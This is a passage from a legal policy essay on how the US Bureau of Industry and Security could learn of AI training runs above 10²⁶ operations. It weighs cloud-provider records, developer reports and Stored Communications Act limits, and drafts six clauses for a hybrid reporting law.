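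Heim and colleagues also propose that American providers could report to an allied government about customers based in that country. The Act bans disclosure only to American government bodies, so it would not prevent this, though the ally's own privacy law might. If BIS arranged for the ally to send every report back to the US government, a customer could argue that BIS was using the ally to evade the Act.

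### A developer just below the threshold

An American developer rents 20,000 accelerators for 130 days, calculates that it used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and files no report. A year later, BIS suspects that the developer crossed the threshold.

A threshold report would give BIS no file to consult. BIS could use its general information powers to ask the developer for its calculation. The demand would probably satisfy *Morton Salt*, which allows an agency to check compliance without evidence of a breach. However, asking would alert the developer, and BIS would have no other source for the answer.

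BIS could check the developer's answer against Larkfield's invoices if Larkfield still had them. A preservation request would not help if Larkfield had already deleted them, but a law requiring cloud providers to keep customer records would prevent that. Even then, officials would need a court order to see the totals, and suspecting that the developer was close to the reporting threshold might not be enough to get one.

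Even the invoices might not establish whether the developer crossed the threshold. They would show that the accelerators could have performed 2.25 × 10²⁶ operations at full speed. The developer would have stayed below the threshold if they ran at 40 per cent of that speed, but crossed it if they ran at 45 per cent. To find out how many operations they actually performed, BIS might need readings from inside the machines or the developer's training logs. If BIS tried to get the logs from Larkfield, a court might require a warrant.

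Egan and Heim expect few disputes like this because they think most customers will use either far less computation than the threshold or far more. That may be true without a reporting rule, but a rule gives developers a reason to stop just below the threshold, at 9 × 10²⁵ for example. Bank customers split up cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Congress made it a crime to do so to avoid a report.

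### A developer with its own data centre

A developer that buys 20,000 accelerators and trains only on those for 145 days owes the same threshold report as a Larkfield customer, and the Stored Communications Act does not restrict that report. Under standing customer records, BIS would have no records to request, because the developer is not a cloud customer. The same gap would arise if a cloud provider trained a model on its own machines.

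BIS could still order the developer to keep usage records about itself, and could subpoena them later. This record-keeping duty is closer to the reporting duty in *Morton Salt* than to a demand to a bank. But nobody independent can check the records. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for companies that own their data centres. An inspector would need either a warrant or a procedure that gave the developer precompliance review.

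The electricity supplier may have independent evidence. If each accelerator and its cooling equipment used 1.4 kilowatts, the data centre would draw 28 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. The government could probably get ordinary meter readings without a warrant. They would show that someone had run a large computing site for five months, but not whether they had used it to train one model or to answer millions of questions.

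### A hybrid law

The four cases suggest using developers' reports as the main source and providers' records to check them. The six clauses below would do that while limiting what the government sees at first. They are a starting point for a drafter, and a finished bill would also need definitions and penalties.

> 1. A developer shall notify the Bureau within 15 days after a training run passes 10²⁶ operations, counting those on every machine it owned or rented for the run. A cloud provider shall notify the Bureau within 15 days after a customer's use passes the same figure in any 12 months, assuming the accelerators ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed. A notice shall contain only the developer's or customer's name, the number and model of accelerators, the hours, the dates and, if a developer files it, the developer's count of operations. A person who knowingly conceals a run from the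 Bureau, or divides one to avoid a notice, commits an offence.

The first clause addresses the objections to vague or sprawling reports. BIS would receive four notices from Larkfield's customers and six from Larkfield, and could ask the other two customers why their notices were missing. A foreign developer that ignored its own duty to notify BIS would still appear in Larkfield's notice. The offence would also let prosecutors seek a court order or a warrant to investigate a hidden run.

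The notices would give BIS no information about a model's abilities or security, and BIS would learn about a run only after it had crossed the threshold. BIS would also get no notice of a dangerous model that took less computation to train. Requiring notice of planned runs would give BIS more time but make the duty to report less definite.

> 2. This Act does not require a provider to install monitoring, collect readings that it does not already collect, or inspect a customer's code, data, models or output.

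This clause makes it much harder for a customer to argue that Larkfield searched its files for the government. The U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* still lets a provider give the police a customer's files if the provider obtained them inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime.

Without new monitoring, Larkfield would have to rely on the assumed 40 per cent. A developer that ran its accelerators at 50 per cent would reach 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations before Larkfield had to file. Larkfield also could not tell BIS which of the six customers had trained a model.

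> 3. A provider shall keep the name, payment details, accelerator models and hours of every account that rents at least 1,000 accelerators at once, for two years after the rental ends. A person that operates at least 1,000 accelerators for its own use shall keep equivalent records of that use. The records shall stay with the company that made them.

The third clause limits the retention duty to 400 of Larkfield's 50,000 accounts and to facts that already appear on invoices. The duty is therefore easier to defend than one that covers every customer. It also preserves evidence about developers just below the threshold and those that own their machines. To avoid the duty by splitting a run across smaller accounts, a developer would need at least eight accounts running for a full year.

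Larkfield could delete its records on the other 49,600 accounts whenever its own policy and other laws allowed. That would make it harder for investigators to find a hacker who had rented a few ordinary servers, and the customer identification rules were originally meant to help them do that. Congress could deal with hackers in a separate law.

> 4. The Bureau may subpoena the records of a named account if it states facts showing that they are relevant to compliance with this Act. It may demand records of unnamed accounts only after showing a judge a reasonable basis to suspect a breach. The company and its customer shall have 14 days to object in court, and no penalty shall accrue until the court rules. The company shall preserve the records in the meantime. The Bureau shall notify the customer, unless a judge permits a delay of up to 90 days. The Bureau shall obtain a warrant before requiring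 a provider to disclose a customer's code, data, models or logs.

The fourth clause gives Larkfield precompliance review and gives its customers the notice that Miller never received from his banks. Its rule for unnamed accounts is based partly on the procedure for tax summonses. If BIS had evidence that someone had divided a run, as in the split-run case, it could ask a judge to approve a demand for every account that stopped between 50 and 100 per cent of the threshold.

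Each inquiry would take longer, and BIS could not browse the 400 accounts to look for unusual patterns. The warrant requirement may be stricter than the Constitution demands for some logs. In the just-below case, it would stop BIS from checking the developer's logs at Larkfield unless BIS could show probable cause that the developer had hidden a run. Officials might accept that limit to avoid years of litigation over which logs are private.

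> 5. Sections 2702 and 2703 of title 18 do not prevent a provider from sending a notice under clause 1, or the Bureau from obtaining records by subpoena under clause 4. They still govern every other disclosure.

The fifth clause names both sections because otherwise section 2702 would block Larkfield's notices and section 2703 would block a subpoena for its usage totals. The exception for child-abuse reports is an imperfect model for this clause because it appears only in section 2702. Still, the amendment history in the U.S. Code shows that Congress has repeatedly added or revised exceptions for customer records.

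The exception would weaken customers' protection, because BIS could obtain a usage total without a criminal investigation. It would also limit oversight, because no other agency could use it. An FBI agent who wanted Larkfield's totals would still have to follow the existing Act.

> 6. The Bureau may use notices and records obtained under this Act only to enforce it and to assess the security of models trained above the threshold. Giving them to another agency is a disclosure and requires a court order naming the developer and the purpose, except in an emergency that threatens life. The Bureau shall delete them after five years, or within 90 days if Congress repeals this Act or a court invalidates it. A developer or customer may sue the United States for a willful breach of this clause and recover at least $10,000.

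Without the sixth clause, BIS would escape control over how it used the information once it had a copy. The clause would require BIS to get a judge's approval if it later wanted to use that copy to help an immigration or tax investigation. The right to sue carries the same minimum award as a suit for wilful violations of the Stored Communications Act.

Investigators would lose some legitimate leads. A tax inspector could not simply ask BIS whether a company that reported no income had rented 20,000 accelerators. After five years, BIS would also lose its record of who had trained the early large models, though a separate provision could let it keep yearly totals without names. A drafter could lengthen the deletion period if BIS explained why it needed older notices, but an open-ended period would leave them available for purposes that nobody had considered when the developers filed them.
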